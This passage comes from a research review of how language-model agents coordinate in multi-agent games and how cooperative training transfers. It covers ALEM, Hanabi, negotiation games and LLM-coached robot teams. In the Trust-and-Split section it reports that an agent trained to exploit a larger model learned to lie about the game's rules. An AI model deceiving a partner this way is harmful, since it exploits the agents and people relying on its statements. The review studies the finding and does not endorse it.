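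The human scores come from three of the researchers, who shared a keyboard and talked freely. They had read the same rules as the language models and didn't practise, though they presumably knew their own game well. On Easy, they had all died by step 478, with a coordination score of 28.3%. On Hard, they stopped at step 455 with everyone alive, so they would probably have scored more by continuing. Gemini's teams averaged about 1,100 steps on Hard, judging by the number of logged turns, but earned slightly less coordination reward and far less base reward than the humans. The comparison is only a rough guide because the humans played just one game at each of two difficulties, both in the same world.

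GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a model that is competent individually but coordinates poorly. Its base score is close to Gemini's, but its coordination score is less than half that of Gemma 4 26B, which is much weaker at the ordinary game. Formatting mistakes can't explain this, since every reply from GPT-5.4 contained a valid action. Gemma 4 26B did well even though more than a third of its attempts had no valid action.

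Another possible explanation for GPT-5.4's result is that it chose to pursue the ordinary achievements. The prompt tells agents to collect as many achievements as they can, and waiting beside a tree for a teammate takes time away from making tools. Rerunning the model with a prompt that rewards only joint tasks would show whether it can coordinate.

Tessera and colleagues also measured how Gemma 4 31B does without the joint tasks. It earned 12.8% of the base reward playing alone, 11.4% with two teammates and no roles, 10.1% with soft roles, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. Three copies of the model unlocked fewer ordinary achievements than one. Penalties for doing another role's job explain part of the drop, and joint tasks take up time, but a team that divided the work well should make up some of this with two extra players. The differences between neighbouring settings are within the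 margin of error, though the overall drop is large.

### Zero-shot play and a billion steps of practice

As far as anyone outside Google can tell, Gemini had no training on ALEM, yet on Hard it matched agents trained for a billion steps. This looks like a large benefit from pre-training. After 100 million steps, the trained agents scored only 5.6% on coordination, well below Gemini.

However, the two sides played under different conditions. The language models received several pages of rules and could explain their plans in sentences. The trained agents had to discover the rules from rewards and could broadcast only a small set of fixed signals. They were also still improving after a billion training steps. When Tessera and colleagues extended the training of their best method to three billion steps, its coordination score was still rising.

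The agents with similar totals also had different strengths. To build a forge, agents have to collect stone, iron and coal, which first requires better and better pickaxes, then meet at the site and build together or within a deadline. Gemini earned 7% of the reward available for construction, averaged over the difficulty levels, while the agents trained for a billion steps earned none. Trial and error rarely produces such a long sequence, and an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. A language model that has read the recipe can aim for the forge from the start. Pre-training seems to help most with this kind of planning, although 7% is still very little.

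Exact timing remains difficult for language models. Handovers were easier for them because the second agent can arrive a few steps late. In the hard synchronous tasks, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models earned 9%. Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 4 26B scored slightly higher for coordination on Hard than the 31B model, and performance within the Qwen family didn't rise steadily with parameter count.

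The trained agents are publicly available as alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines*, under a licence that allows anyone to use them. Researchers could therefore replace one language model in a team with a trained agent, or one trained agent with a language model. Neither type has played with the other, so this test would show how much each type's score depends on having teammates of the same type.

### Messages, notes and reasoning

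Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the set-up one at a time to find out what the coordination depends on. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B on Hard. They could turn off Gemma's reasoning but could only reduce Gemini's to the lowest setting.

| | Gemini, base | Gemini, coordination | Gemma, base | Gemma, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 13.8% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
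| No messages | 11.6% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| No private notes | 13.6% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Little or no reasoning | 10.3% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Without messages, Gemini lost more than two thirds of its coordination score but little of its base score. Reducing its reasoning lowered both scores, as expected if reasoning helps with all kinds of planning.

Blocking messages made no significant difference to the programming agents in CooperBench. One likely reason is that they had to rely on reports about code they couldn't see, whereas agents in ALEM can use a message immediately and check it by looking. For example, if a teammate in ALEM says it will strike the tree in the next step, the agent can see whether the teammate is standing beside the tree.

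Tessera and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label about 7,200 messages, notes and passages of reasoning. The two models' messages differed most in planning. About 51% of Gemini's messages set out at least two future steps in order, compared with 20% of Gemma's. Gemini's messages also coordinated when to act more often (36% against 22%), for example by naming the step for a joint action. Gemini also proposed shared targets and assigned actions more often, but those two differences were unclear on Hard alone.

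Their notes differed even more. At step 9 of one game, Gemini's note for the warrior contained a plan to finish a handover immediately, walk west in step 10 and give wood to the forager in step 11, based on a prediction that the forager would request wood in step 10. Gemma's notes mostly repeated positions and other facts that would appear in the next observation anyway. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's, which may be why Gemini lost about four points without its notes and Gemma lost almost none.

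When Gemma had to play without reasoning, it began to reason in its notes. The notes grew by half, and the share containing words about the future doubled to 74%, but Gemma's scores still fell.

The labels come from a model in the same family as Gemini, and nobody compared them with human judgements. They describe only the full set-up, so they can suggest why messages matter but can't prove it. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question, according to a simple word count. The agents announced plans and gave instructions but rarely checked that they had understood each other, whereas the best pairs in *The Collaboration Gap* did so from the first message.

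### What the rules in the prompt contributed

Since ALEM inherits much of its crafting from Craftax, a model may know from pre-training that wood comes before stone and stone before iron. Tessera and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma 4 31B three amounts of information, again on Hard:

| Information in the prompt | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions, names of achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% |
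| The same, plus a guide to survival, roles and crafting | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus rules for joint tasks and cues during play | 7.3% | 8.8% |

Gemma earned about as much base reward with almost no explanation as with everything explained. It must have used prior knowledge of such games or inferred the progression from names like "Make Stone Pickaxe". The crafting guide seems to add about three points, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

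Gemma earned almost nothing from joint tasks until it received the rules and cues, which together added 8 points. Base reward fell at the same time, probably because the agents now spent time on joint tasks.

The requirements are random, so background knowledge could not tell an agent that a particular tree needs two people. In the two settings without cues, an agent would only find that its blows had no effect. Failure there therefore doesn't show that Gemma learned nothing about teamwork in pre-training. The full set-up tests whether a model can carry out a joint procedure that someone has explained to it, and pre-training evidently helps with that. It is a much weaker test of whether a model can discover the procedure itself.

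After several failed attempts at a tree, a good team could still have discovered something if an agent had called a teammate over, tried again together, and written down what happened. This rarely occurs, perhaps because agents seldom write about what they have already tried. In the full set-up, only 7% of Gemma's notes and 9% of Gemini's contained words that referred to past events, such as "tried" or "failed". Models that do see the last eight turns may have little reason to keep a longer record, but an agent that doesn't record failures can't learn much from them over hundreds of steps.

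The experiment also added the written rules and the cues shown during play at the same time, so either could be responsible for most of the gain. A version with the rules but no cues would show whether models can work out for themselves which targets need help.

### What "zero-shot" leaves open

None of the 13 models can have trained on ALEM itself from public sources, because the newest came out in April 2026 and Tessera and colleagues first published the benchmark in June. Craftax, however, had been public for much longer.

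General multi-agent training is harder to rule out. The companies don't disclose all their training data, and they have good reason to train models to work with other agents, since customers increasingly use several at once. A zero-shot score may therefore reflect such training. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 in coordination might come from this training, from better general planning or from a tendency to write plans down. Without access to the training records, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

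The scores cover only models from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 now have successors, and the tests included no Claude models. Tessera and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for newer models, but they have also published transcripts of the games, which later models may be trained on. The random layouts prevent a model from remembering where to go, but the transcripts could teach it the rules of joint tasks and useful ways to phrase a plan. Repeating the disclosure test would help, though a future model that coordinated well without being given the rules might have either discovered them in play or learned them from the transcripts.

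### Teams of different models

In all these tests, the partners were copies of one model. Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams on Hard that each mixed three models, and compared each team's coordination score with the average its three models got when working with their own copies. The mixed teams scored lower every time, by 3.3 points on average. The table also gives the score of whichever of the three models did worst with its own copies.

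| Warrior, forager, miner | Average of the models' own teams | Lowest of those teams | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 7.2% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B | 10.2% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 11.9% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B, Gemini | 11.9% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

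Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their conventions or plans. That could be true, but the average is a demanding standard for a mixed team. When a task needs two agents in the same step, it fails if either makes a mistake, so a strong player can't make up for a weak one. A mixed team should therefore score somewhere between its weakest member's own team and the average, even if all its members share the same conventions. The first three teams did, and so did most of the mixed pairs in *The Collaboration Gap*.

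The team with Gemini as warrior is harder to explain this way. It scored 5.0%, although even the weakest of its three models scores 8.8% when teamed with copies of itself. When the same models rotated roles and Gemini became the miner, the score rose to 8.6%. On Hard, only the miner can make pickaxes reliably, so the team may depend on it for stone and ore, and the strongest player may be more useful in that role. But the rotation changed all three roles, and each version played only ten games. Tessera and colleagues treat the mixed-team results as initial evidence.

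Base scores, by contrast, rose in five of the six teams, and the average gain was 1.1 points. An ordinary achievement counts if any agent unlocks it, so three models with different strengths could unlock more achievements than three copies of one model. If that explains the gain, mixing models would help only with work that agents can do separately.

To test the role of conventions directly, researchers could give every agent the same short protocol for joint tasks, such as naming the target, each agent's side and the step in which to act. If mixed teams then lost less performance relative to their baseline, mismatched conventions probably caused part of the original loss.

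### Pursuit with images

Results from a text-based survival game are weak evidence about models that have to work from images. *Zero-Shot Utility and Efficient Adaptation in Vision-Language Multi-Agent Control*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, tests vision-language models in a cooperative pursuit task where each agent sees only its own surroundings. The researchers first measure performance on the original task, then vary the visual appearance, the meaning attached to elements of the scene, the layout of the observations, the number of agents and the size of the environment.

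Changing the colours doesn't change the teamwork a task requires, so a drop in performance would suggest a problem with perception. Adding or removing pursuers can require the agents to divide the work differently, because three may be able to surround a target in a way that two can't.

The researchers compare vision-language models without any task training, the same kind of models after adaptation, reinforcement learning agents at the start of training and fully trained agents. They adapt the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction,

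W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has nearly 17 million entries. A correction of rank 16 has about 131,000, so a modest number of examples can be enough to train it.

Before adaptation, the vision-language models behaved usefully, while the reinforcement learning agents could do almost nothing at the start of training. The results after adaptation are more informative, because an untrained network is easy to outperform. With 1,000 to 25,000 expert demonstrations, the vision-language models became competitive over long episodes and were especially robust to changes in the appearance or meaning of things. The fully trained reinforcement learning agents remained best on the original task and on some variants that depended heavily on coordination.

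This fits the results from ALEM. Pre-training on images and text gives a model many ways to recognise an object that looks different or has a different name, while a policy trained in one environment lacks this background. Pre-training helps less with moving several pursuers in on the same target, which the trained agents had practised at length.

The demonstrations also require an expert that can already do the task. If that expert is a trained policy, any comparison of total effort should include its training. Measuring the gain from transfer would also require a network that has no pre-training and learns from the same demonstrations. If that network learned the original task as quickly as the vision-language model but failed when the colours changed, the benefit of pre-training would be in perception. If the vision-language model did better when the number of pursuers changed, that would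 be better evidence that pre-training had given it some knowledge of teamwork.

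## Training language models on cooperative tasks

The language models in ALEM were used as released. Researchers can also train a model on one cooperative task and test whether it becomes a better teammate in others. This training usually improves performance on the task itself. Gains on other tasks are harder to interpret, because a model that practises a cooperative game thousands of times may also get better at following instructions, keeping track of events or thinking before it answers. These skills help a model working alone as much as one working in a team.

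### How far solo training carries

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a point of comparison from single-agent tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments at a time: a web shop, a search engine for answering questions, a Minecraft-style crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They then tested each trained model in all five environments, scoring its performance from 0 to 100.

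In the environment where a model had trained, its score rose by an average of about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other four environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points.

The averages combine very different results. Training on search questions raised the larger model's score in the web shop from 29 to 47, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Training in the grid world instead lowered the score from 29 to 10, because the model had come to depend on the list of available actions that the grid world provides at every step.

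The scales differ too much for exact comparisons, but a cooperative method that adds about three points on new tasks does roughly as well as solo training. Larger gains, or gains that appear only when the model has teammates, would be better evidence that the model has learned to coordinate.

### Rated moves and shared rewards

One way to teach a model to cooperate is to fine-tune it on recordings of good play. Plain behaviour cloning teaches the model nothing about the moves the expert rejected. If the recordings also include a rating for every available move, the model can try its own moves and learn from their ratings. It doesn't need a partner for this, because the situations come from finished games.

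The other way is to let several copies of a model work together and reward them all for the team's result. Most of this research uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's reward r is compared with the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).

Training then makes replies with a positive A more likely and replies with a negative A less likely.

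Comparing replies is fair only if they all answer the same prompt. In a team, the prompt includes what the teammates have done so far, so two runs that start identically soon have different prompts. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) solve this by comparing several replies to the same prompt at every turn. In a team of a programmer and a tester, for example, the programmer writes four replies to one prompt, and only the best one enters the conversation. The tester then does the same.

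Each agent's reward is

r = α · r(team) + r(own),

where α sets the weight of the team's result. The team reward is the share of a reliable set of tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward depends on whether a correct program passes the tests it wrote, so it can earn something for good tests even if its partner's code is bad.

On long planning tasks, the trained teams reached 96 to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14 to 47% for single agents trained by reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that training a team can improve performance. We can't tell from these results whether the programmer would work well with a different tester or in a different kind of team.

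Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to joint writing and programming in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A workshop paper on the same method, *Improved Multi-Agent Collaboration with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, argues against relying on individual rewards because developers then have to design a complicated one for each agent. However, a shared reward doesn't identify which agent earned it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 relevant works and finds only one that estimates how much difference a single message made.

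### Seventeen models play Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, trained with rated moves and tested the result on other tasks. They first measured how well 17 existing models play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Every model played ten games at each team size with the same random seeds. A team that ran out of lives kept the points it had scored.

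The researchers used three prompts, which they named after characters from Sherlock Holmes:

| Prompt | What each player receives |
|---|---|
| Watson | The current state of the game and what the hints have directly revealed |
| Sherlock | The same, plus a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities |
| Mycroft | Direct hints about its own cards, plus its own notes and reasoning from its previous turn |

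Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with the Watson prompt, while the others scored below 10. The best models averaged 15 to 18. R3D2, the specialised Hanabi agent, scores about 20 with up to four players and 18 with five. Experienced human players score between 18 and 23.

The four strongest models scored an average of 2.7 points lower with the Mycroft prompt than with Sherlock, where the game software tracked the possibilities for them. Part of Hanabi's difficulty for language models is therefore tracking those possibilities. This matters for the transfer tests because better tracking is useful with or without teammates.

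Ramesh and colleagues also put one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams that were otherwise all o4-mini. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, by contrast, did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. The language models had no private conventions from self-play to interfere with playing alongside a different model, although one pair of models is limited evidence.

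### A small model learns from ratings

Ramesh and colleagues turned the games into two datasets. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games with every prompt and reply. HanabiRewards contains 560 games in which every legal move has a rating from −1 to 1. Language models supplied the ratings, so some of them may be wrong.

They used this data to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which initially scored about 4.8 points with the Sherlock prompt. Imitating games by o3 and Grok 3 Mini raised its score to roughly 5.8. The model learned some useful habits, such as giving early hints about cards of rank 1 and then playing them.

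Reinforcement learning on about 6,000 samples from o3's games worked much better, raising the score to about 12.3. This was 4.2 points above GPT-4.1, the best model that doesn't reason at length, and about 3 points below o4-mini. With the Mycroft prompt, the score rose from about 1.7 to 8.3. Each average comes from only 20 games, but gains this large can't plausibly be luck.

This may have worked better than imitation because the ratings also covered the moves that o3 didn't make. However, the comparison is confounded because the two methods used different games and imitation used only the Sherlock prompt.

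The model trained without a partner, even though the game was cooperative. It saw one situation at a time from a finished game, chose a move and received a score. No teammate reacted to the move, so the model couldn't learn from experience that a hint had been misunderstood. It learned about partners only through the scores.

### Which gains are about coordination?

The trained model was then tested on four tasks unrelated to Hanabi. The first is a group guessing game in which ten copies of the model each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target within 50 rounds. The agents are not told each other's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they are told only whether the sum was too high or too low. The other three are EventQA, which has multiple-choice questions about events in long texts, IFBench, which tests instruction following, and AIME, a mathematics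 competition.

| Test | Teammates | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group guessing, first run of 200 games | 9 | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing, second run of 200 games | 9 | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| EventQA, shortest texts | None | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| EventQA, longest texts | None | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench, average of ten attempts | None | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025, average of ten attempts | None | 48.7% | 50.0% |

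Only the guessing game involves coordination. It is difficult because identical agents tend to react in the same way. Suppose the sum is 3 too low. If all ten agents add 1, it becomes 7 too high, and if they all then subtract 1, it is 3 too low again. To hit the target, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

The gain of 11 to 12 points is large by Xi and colleagues' yardstick, and the game does not share Hanabi's hints or cards, so this is some of the better evidence that cooperative training transfers. A simpler explanation is that the agent remembers its earlier guesses and takes smaller steps as it gets closer, which would help the group even if the agent never thought about the others. This is plausible because the EventQA improvement was largest for the longest texts, where keeping track of events is hardest.

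Testing the trained model on a solo version of the guessing game could help separate the two explanations. If the model also got much better at finding a hidden number by itself, the gain would probably come from bookkeeping. A model trained in the same way on rated moves from a solo card game would be another useful control.

The other two results mainly show that the training did no harm. The change on IFBench is within the margin of error, and the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 73.3%.

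### From board games to working in teams

Self-play gives the model an opponent or partner that responds to its moves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. All three games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that position is weaker evidence that the model played well. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the final result R for each game and role, and trains on A = R − b. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and wrote empty thoughts before each move.

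Training on several games raised the average score of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while training the model to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games raised it only to 39.7%. None of the eight tests involves a teammate. The three base models, which had little or no training in following instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while an instruction-tuned Llama model gained 2. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to reason before answering, which any game with a clear result might teach.

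In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi and tested the trained models in teams. They also changed how actions earn credit. For each turn, MARSHAL adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game and subtracts the average for the player's role. A hint earns no immediate reward, but if a teammate uses it to play a card two turns later, the point counts towards the hint.

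Yuan and colleagues first tested the models on harder games they hadn't practised, including a larger version of Hanabi, a cooperative game. A model trained on the small version of Hanabi scored 33.9 on the larger one, on a scale adjusted to compare games. Models trained solely on a competitive game scored only about four points lower, with 29.8 for the one trained on noughts and crosses and 29.4 for the one trained on poker.

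The team tests used two existing systems. In multi-agent debate (MAD), models argue for different answers before a judge. In AutoGen, two agents work towards an answer through conversation. The table shows how much each kind of training changed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Training | Alone | In debate | In AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
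| SPIRAL | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Noughts and crosses | +2.8 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Kuhn poker | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Small Hanabi | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| All three games | +2.1 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

In the last row, the gains are larger in teams than alone, as one would expect if the games taught something about working with others. SPIRAL shows the reverse. However, the differences are small, and Kuhn poker helped in AutoGen as much as Hanabi did, although poker players have no reason to cooperate. The most striking result, a gain of 10 points on AIME in AutoGen, amounts to 3 problems out of 30.

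The solo scores are also an uncertain baseline. On one set of algebra questions, the untrained model scored 40% alone and 81% in debate. A gap that large probably comes from differences in how the two tests were run, so comparing solo scores with debate scores is risky.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of failed debates is more informative because it measures what happens between the agents. On difficult science questions, failures in which agents ignored each other or strayed from the task fell by 11.5% after training, while problems such as bad formatting and repetition fell by about 7%. Better attention to a long conversation could also produce this result.

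The training opponent also affects transfer. A model that learned Kuhn poker against a fixed expert played poker reasonably well but scored zero in all five other games. The model trained by self-play did not score zero in all five.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains models in the kind of discussion they will later have, rather than in games. Several models answer a question separately and then discuss their answers. A verifier scores the outcome, and this score is the reward for training the models together. Park and colleagues report that training the models together improved collaboration, including in subject areas that weren't part of the training, while training one model alone was not enough to produce effective collaboration.

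Most of the other studies lack this control, which compares joint training with solo training. The transfer is fairly narrow, though. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the discussion follows a fixed procedure and all the agents have the same role. When the subject changes, the agents can keep working together in the way they practised.

### Economics problems as preparation for games

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, test whether a model can learn about interaction without interacting. They built their model, Recon, by training a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, first to imitate 868 worked solutions to economics and logic problems, then by reinforcement learning on 1,800 problems. The number of correct answers on 300 new problems rose from 145 to 186.

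Zhou and colleagues then had two copies of the model play ten simple games, 20 times each, and counted how often they reached a Nash equilibrium. This is an outcome where neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. The average rate rose from 59 to 69%, but an equilibrium isn't always good for the players:

| Game | Before training | After training | What an equilibrium means |
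|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 95% | 100% | Both players betray each other |
| Stag Hunt | 50% | 60% | Both take the risky joint option, or both play safe |
| Battle of the Sexes | 10% | 20% | Both pick the same option, though each prefers a different one |
| Wait-Go | 25% | 65% | One player goes and the other waits |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would do better if they cooperated, but Recon's perfect score means that the copies never did. The rise in Stag Hunt is two more games out of 20. In Battle of the Sexes, players who tossed a coin would match half the time, but Recon's copies matched only a fifth of the time. Two copies that reason alike may each choose their own favourite, in which case they never match.

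Among games where the players have to settle on different actions, the model clearly improved only in Wait-Go. The other large gains came in games where players take turns, in which a model can often find the equilibrium by working backwards from the end. Training on economics seems to have improved the model's analysis of games much more than its ability to agree with a partner when several solutions are equally sensible.

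### Partners with goals of their own

A model trained only with cooperative partners may later meet a partner that takes advantage of it. The Prisoner's Dilemma exposes this problem, which a fully shared reward hides. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies it with a game called Trust-and-Split.

Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims. Afterwards, both players see the hands and the claims.

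The best joint strategy is to report hands honestly and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. This earns a total of 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each if both hold the winning hand equally often. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in three ways. The table shows the average points per round for each kind of training.

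| Training | With a copy of itself | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent maximises its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both maximise their combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Rewarding each agent for its own result produced greedy models, as it did with other model families and in two other games. Models trained on a combined reward cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves, but a greedy partner could easily exploit them, scoring 50.6 points to their 17.5. As with the two fine-tuned drivers, testing a model only with a copy of itself would hide this weakness.

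Advantage Alignment changes the training signal to teach reciprocity. If A¹ and A² measure how much better than expected things are going for the agent and its partner, the agent at time t learns from

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where the sum covers earlier rounds, γ gives more weight to recent ones and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that cost the partner something. In one game, the trained agent answered a greedy claim with a greedy claim, then went back to cooperating when its partner did.

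Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a fixed opponent. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it, partly by lying about which hand beats which. An agent trained against the Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate, because that earned more.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The tests also used new partners in a familiar game, so it is still untested whether a model that has learned reciprocity in Trust-and-Split would use it in a different negotiation.

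### Learning from each other's attempts

Models can also learn collectively without working on a task together. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight Qwen2.5 models, each with half a billion parameters, on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Each model answered its own questions and could also learn from answers the others shared as plain text. Every model trained on answers to eight questions per round, and only the proportion that came from other models varied.

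| Own questions | Questions from others | Total reward over training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | +95% |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | +68% |

An even split nearly doubled the total reward. When one model found a way to solve a type of puzzle, the others could learn it from the shared answers. The correct answer format spread so quickly that the researchers dropped a separate reward for it.

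When six of eight questions came from other models, progress became unstable, and the models repeatedly learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that this happened because strong models were learning from the answers of weaker ones, and because each model took many answers from the shared pool but contributed few, which lowered the pool's quality.

Some of the benefit may come from selection instead of sharing. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, they all score the same as the group's average, so they give GRPO no training signal. The models that shared could discard such questions and choose more useful ones from the pool, while the models that trained alone had to use everything they produced. A fairer baseline would let a model that trains alone generate extra questions and discard the uninformative ones too.

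A larger public trial, run on thousands of participants' computers, gives some support to this explanation. The models in this trial picked shared answers at random, without discarding the useless ones. The same kind of Qwen2.5 model still did better with sharing after about 175 rounds, but a slightly larger and stronger Qwen3 model did no better with sharing than alone.

In both experiments, each model solved its test puzzles alone, so the scores measure how well skills spread through a group but not whether its members could work together.

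## Pre-trained models as coaches and organisers of teams

A model can also help a team coordinate without being one of its members. A language model that has never controlled a motor may have learned from text about moving furniture that two robots should both grip a table firmly before either lifts it. It can then write a series of training exercises for the robots, or a reward for keeping the table level. In a team of language model agents, it can assign the parts of a job and set their order. If what the model has learned about coordination applies across tasks, a team could benefit from it even when none of the team's policies transfer.

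### A coach for robot teams

Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, use general-purpose models to coach robots that learn by MARL. Take two robot arms that have to lift a pot by its handles. The coaching has four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes several training plans and merges them into one. For the pot, the arms first approach the handles, then grip them, then lift together. Each stage refers to quantities that the simulator measures, such as the distance from each arm to its handle.
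2. GPT-4o writes a reward function for the current stage as Python code, with a separate term for each aim, such as height or balance. The whole team shares the reward. Reinforcement learning then trains one policy, which each arm follows using its own observations.
3. A vision-language model, o4-mini, receives pictures and measurements from trial runs and judges whether the policy has completed the stage.
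4. If it hasn't, o4-mini receives graphs of how each reward term changed during training and suggests a correction. GPT-4o rewrites the reward, and the robots train again. After three unsuccessful rewrites, the language model picks the best policy so far and the plan moves on.

In one run, the arms never raised the pot the 5 cm that the stage required. o4-mini's diagnosis was that the lifting reward was too weak compared with the balance reward. This makes sense, because a pot left on the table is already level. The lifting term also squared the height, so small heights earned very little. If the formula uses metres, lifting the pot 5 cm earned 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 under the old reward and 200 × 0.05 = 10 under the new one. The new reward also halved the weight on balance, and the next policy raised the pot 5 cm.

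The coach changes only R, the reward in the Dec-POMDP tuple. A plan with K stages is a list of rewards, R₁ to R_K, meant to produce a policy that can do the original task after training on each in turn. Each stage starts from the previous stage's policy. At each new stage, Choi and colleagues reset the policy's randomness to its initial level and replace the network that estimates future reward, because a policy that has settled into the old stage may otherwise explore too little to learn the new one.

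### Three tasks and two real robots

Choi and colleagues tested CRAFT on three simulated tasks. In Gate, two four-legged robots have to pass through a narrow gate without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot balances a seesaw while the other climbs it to reach a platform. In Lift, two arms have to raise a pot by 10 cm without tilting it more than 30 degrees. Each robot receives its partner's position but not its partner's next action.

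The table compares CRAFT with training on the reward supplied with each environment, and with training directly on the full task using CRAFT's final reward. Eureka and CurricuLLM are earlier methods in which a language model writes the rewards.

| Method | Training in stages? | Rewrites rewards? | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's own reward | No | No | 1% | 0% | 1% |
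| CRAFT's final reward, full task only | No | No | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Eureka | No | Yes | 83% | 15% | 41% |
| CurricuLLM | Yes | No | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| CRAFT | Yes | Yes | 78% | 59% | 95% |

Stages helped most in Seesaw and Lift, where the robots have to do several things in the right order. Eureka did as well as CRAFT in Gate without using stages. To match CRAFT's budget, Choi and colleagues gave Eureka nine training runs instead of its usual 80, so it might have done better on other tasks with more computation.

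The scores are averages of each method's best three attempts out of five, so they don't show how often an attempt fails completely. CRAFT's other two attempts at Seesaw scored zero, so its average over all five is about 36%. CurricuLLM's 25% in Lift comes from one attempt that reached 76% and two that scored zero. Choi and colleagues reasonably point out that developers can discard failed attempts in simulation and deploy only the policies that work, but each discarded attempt still requires a full round of training.

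o4-mini was a strict judge. Of the 35 policies tested on the final tasks, it accepted 7 of the 12 that worked and none of the 23 that didn't. Wrongly rejecting a policy only leads to extra training, but wrongly accepting one could spoil every later stage. However, o4-mini relied more on the measurements than on the pictures, so it may judge less well when success is hard to measure.

A policy trained in the simulated Gate task controlled two real robots, a Unitree Go1 and a Unitree Go2, without further training. The robots succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. A motion capture system gave each robot both robots' positions, so they didn't have to find each other with their own sensors. The test shows transfer from simulation to reality, but the task and the partner's policy stayed the same.

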